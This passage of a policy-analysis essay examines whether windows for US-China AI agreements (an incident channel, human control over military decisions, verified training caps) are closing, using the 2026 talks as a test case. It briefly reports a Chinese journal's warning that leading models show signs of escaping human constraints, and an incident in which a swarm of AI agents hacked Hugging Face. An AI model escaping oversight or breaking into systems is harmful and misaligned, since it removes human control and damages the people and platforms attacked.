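Publishing a warning can also help a government cheat. If analysts publish the date after which inspectors will no longer find hidden training runs, a government that plans to break a training cap learns how long to wait. Keeping the warning secret avoids this, but then rival governments can't respond to it.

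The objection is weaker when the companies are already building as fast as they can, because they can't speed up much more. It also depends on the warning. A warning that a rival will soon be too far ahead to bargain encourages a race. A warning that neither side will be able to check the other after about 2031 gives neither an advantage, and the natural response is to build monitoring equipment, which doesn't make anyone's AI more capable. It is probably safest to warn leaders privately first, so that they have an offer ready to publish when the date becomes public.

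## The US-China AI talks of 2026 as a test case

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The talks did not resume until September 2026, when the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, and the trade truce between their countries ends on January 10, 2027. The outcome is not yet known, so an analyst can use this case to try out the steps for dating a closing window.

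### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. He and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue there but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum by Stanford-based DigiChina, were unsure how promising the summit's new consultation channels were.

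Relations over AI then got worse. On September 8, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. China called the accusation "groundless".

Twelve days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The two sides held an AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's Commerce Ministry. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how this would work. The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing had not accepted the proposal by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident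 alert system to China* (2026).

Beijing accepted the idea within the week. Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25 and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The official list of results from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), places AI seventh, with an AI dialogue that would meet again in November and a channel for AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and the presidents extended the trade truce by two months.

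On November 16 Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. On November 20 Bessent announced the understanding about humans in military decisions.

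### What both governments have confirmed

The Chinese report on Shenzhen, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is much vaguer about AI than the American statements.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Next exchange "by November 2026" | Next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
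| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Trump | Not mentioned |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Only a general call by Xi to keep AI under human control |

Both governments have published a commitment to the incident channel, so an analyst can treat it as agreed. The military understanding rests so far on the US account of a conversation. Bessent had a reason to play it up, since he called the trade discussion "robust" but gave no specifics. Xinhua did not mention the understanding, perhaps because Beijing does not regard the matter as settled, or only because the agency kept its report short and general.

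It is also unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the round of the dialogue due in November. Bessent had said that it would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's report does not mention the dialogue.

### Four readings of the talks

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, considers the channel a modest step forward. Lim and Kok quote him as saying that it could be the first mechanism between the two countries designed for AI crises. He thinks it requires them only to admit that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials support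 the talks because they think Washington will learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Because that argument is public, it also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to reveal less.

People who want a lasting AI slowdown need the talks to produce an agreement on the pace of development, not just a communication channel. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in an essay published on September 12, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Someone who believes both can support only a short American slowdown unless China slows down as well.

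The most encouraging sign for supporters of an agreement came from China in November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

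The essay is good evidence that the party lets its members take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence of what Chinese negotiators would sign, because a theory journal does not set their instructions and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen were much milder.

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change," because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. Bessent's remarks the day after Shenzhen support this view. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

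Many Chinese commentators saw the talks as part of an American effort to hold China back. In the summer, Asia Times (2026) reported that they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and would tighten its controls anyway. They were right about the controls. Their account of the motive is less convincing, since the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. But Beijing's suspicion, justified or not, affects what it will accept. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, says China sees the Americans' "zero sum" attitude as the main problem.

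Most of these views are compatible. Harjani, for example, thinks the channel is easily within reach and that the race will continue. The optimists are mostly talking about notification and the skeptics about limits, so an analyst has to judge each agreement separately.

### Incident notification

The two governments could agree to tell each other promptly when an AI system in their own country causes serious harm that could spread abroad or look like an attack. This agreement would need little verification as long as reporting is voluntary. Each side would mainly need to know that the other will answer, and the record on this is poor. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The two governments could check their communication line with regular test messages, as Washington and Moscow did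 with their hotline, but a nervous official might still not answer.

Both governments accept the idea, but they have not settled the details. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

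In July, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models. Under Bessent's wording, American officials would have had to decide whether a break-in at a private company threatened national security and whether the danger extended to China. They could have sent an alert only after one of the companies told them about the break-in. Harjani considers the private sector's absence from the proposal a serious gap.

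The channel would be useful as soon as it worked, and it could be set up quickly. American and Soviet negotiators signed the memorandum on the Moscow hotline on June 20, 1963, and the line opened ten weeks later, on August 30. The same interval after the Washington summit ended on December 4, 2026. But the 1963 memorandum had an annex specifying the cable route and the equipment, while the published commitment of September 2026 is one sentence long.

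All three conditions therefore hold for a voluntary channel. No technical trend threatens it, so the window would mainly close for political reasons. Chip controls alone probably wouldn't close it. China agreed to the channel less than three weeks after the accusations about distillation, and Xi still met Trump three days after the new chip restrictions.

The end of the trade truce is a greater danger, because the AI dialogue takes place within the trade consultations and Bessent and He lead both. If the consultations broke down, the AI talks would lose their forum and their leaders. BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep the truce, but according to AsiaOne, whether it lasts appears to depend on their meeting in Miami. The AI dialogue also depends on Bessent's attention, since he made it his priority before the Washington summit.

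If the window closed for political reasons, it would probably reopen in time, as it did after Geneva. In the meantime, a serious incident could happen while the two countries had no channel for discussing it.

### Human control in military decisions

Bessent described the understanding in two ways in the same interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved. If an officer launched a drone that chose its own target, that would break the first rule but might satisfy the second. In a November 28 article, Udinmwen took the narrower view, that AI should not launch major strikes on its own.

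Neither version can be verified by any means the two armies would accept. The presidential initiatives of 1991 showed that verification is not always necessary if neither side would lose much when the other cheated. That may be true of keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, because a government that handed the decision to an AI system would gain a few minutes and risk a war it did not want. Biden and Xi had already affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision.

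This is not true of drones. A drone that can pick its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, so an army that secretly broke the rule could win battles against one that obeyed it. Generals on both sides will see this and are likely to build such weapons in case the other side cheats.

The window therefore looks open for a narrow promise about nuclear weapons, and perhaps about the start of a major operation, but not for one covering every weapon. Beijing still has to confirm even the narrow promise. Xi's call to keep AI under human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but it could equally refer to chatbots.

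A narrow promise would still come in time if neither army has yet given AI the authority to start a major operation. An army that had built its command system around such authority would be much less willing to make the promise. The trade truce matters less because the armed forces are negotiating their crisis memorandum separately. Changes of leadership matter more because the understanding seems to exist only in the memory of those present. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next president would inherit no written agreement. A confrontation over Taiwan, which Xi also raised in Shenzhen, could end the understanding sooner.

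### Verified limits on training

The third agreement is a verified cap on training compute. The parties could check it today only by admitting inspectors to each other's data centres. A cap that leaves small groups of chips unmonitored will probably become unreliable around the start of 2031.

Neither government now accepts a cap. Trump opposes strong regulation, and Bessent wants American laboratories to stay ahead. China objects to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to Lim and Kok. A cap at a level that American companies have reached and Chinese ones have not would look to Beijing much as the American offer on multiple warheads looked to Moscow in 1970. A cap high enough to let China catch up would be hard to defend in Washington.

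Negotiators would also have to discuss chips. The two sides made progress in September partly by leaving export controls out, but they cannot verify a cap on training without counting chips and agreeing who may have them. The obvious bargain would be American chips in exchange for Chinese consent to inspections, but that offer may be losing value. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. If they are many years behind, as he also thinks, they may still come to want the American chips.

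Timing is the most awkward part. If talks on a cap took two and a half years, as SALT I did, and inspections took another six to twelve months to set up, talks would have to start between mid-2027 and early 2028 for the cap to be working by 2031. If they began only when the next American president takes office in January 2029, the two countries would sign in mid-2031, when a cap would no longer be reliable.

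A president who wanted a cap in 2029 could make up the lost time only if someone had already drafted a text and tested the monitoring equipment. In 1963, negotiators in Moscow agreed on the partial test ban in only about ten days because they already had a draft. An administration that opposes a cap could still fund the equipment without committing itself to anything, but it has little reason to.

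The window for a verified cap is therefore not open, although it could open before the technical date. Chip controls affect it more than the truce does. They let Washington slow Chinese training without giving anything up, which weakens the American case for a treaty, and they confirm Beijing's fear of containment. Republicans lost heavily in the midterms of November 2026, but this matters less than one might expect, because a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators and so would still need support from both parties. In China, the Communist Party's next congress, due in 2027, will choose the leadership that would have to approve inspections.

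### What to watch

| Agreement | Suggests the window is closing | Suggests it is open or opening | When to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | The truce lapses; AI officials stop meeting | Both governments name contacts and exchange a test message | Miami summit, mid-December; January 10, 2027 |
| Human control in military use | A Chinese spokesperson denies the understanding; either army gives AI authority to start an operation | Both governments publish the same sentence; the military memorandum includes it | Signing of the memorandum |
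| Verified limits on training | Either government bans foreign inspectors by law; Chinese companies no longer need foreign chips | The dialogue sets up a joint technical group on verification; export controls join the agenda | Party congress in 2027; American election in 2028 |

Two of these signs are ambiguous. Beijing might put export controls on the agenda only because it wants them lifted, with no interest in a cap. Officials might stop meeting because the channel worked and they had little left to discuss. An analyst should write down in advance which explanation would count as a sign and what further evidence would show which one is right.

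### A sample warning

Incident notification suits an opportunity warning best, because it is the only one of the three agreements that clearly meets all three conditions now. To estimate the risk, an analyst might put the chance that the truce lapses at 30 per cent, since the presidents reportedly want to keep it but have not yet extended it. If it lapses, the chance that AI talks stop for about six months might be 60 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance might be only 10 per cent, because the talks have already survived two disputes. The overall risk is then

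0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

These inputs are judgements, and another analyst could defend different ones. The warning below is an illustration and does not come from any government.

> **Illustration: opportunity warning, December 5, 2026**
>
> The Miami summit in mid-December is the last scheduled chance for the US and Chinese presidents to settle the details of a working channel for AI incidents before the trade truce ends on January 10. Both governments have promised the channel, but neither has said which incidents count or who will answer. There is about a 25 per cent chance that they will hold no official AI talks between January 10 and June 30. Confidence in this estimate is moderate because the talks have survived two disputes but depend on trade negotiations. The chance would rise to 60 per cent if the truce lapsed and fall to 10 per cent if the presidents extended it. A list of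 contacts and an agreed definition of an incident would be enough to start the channel.
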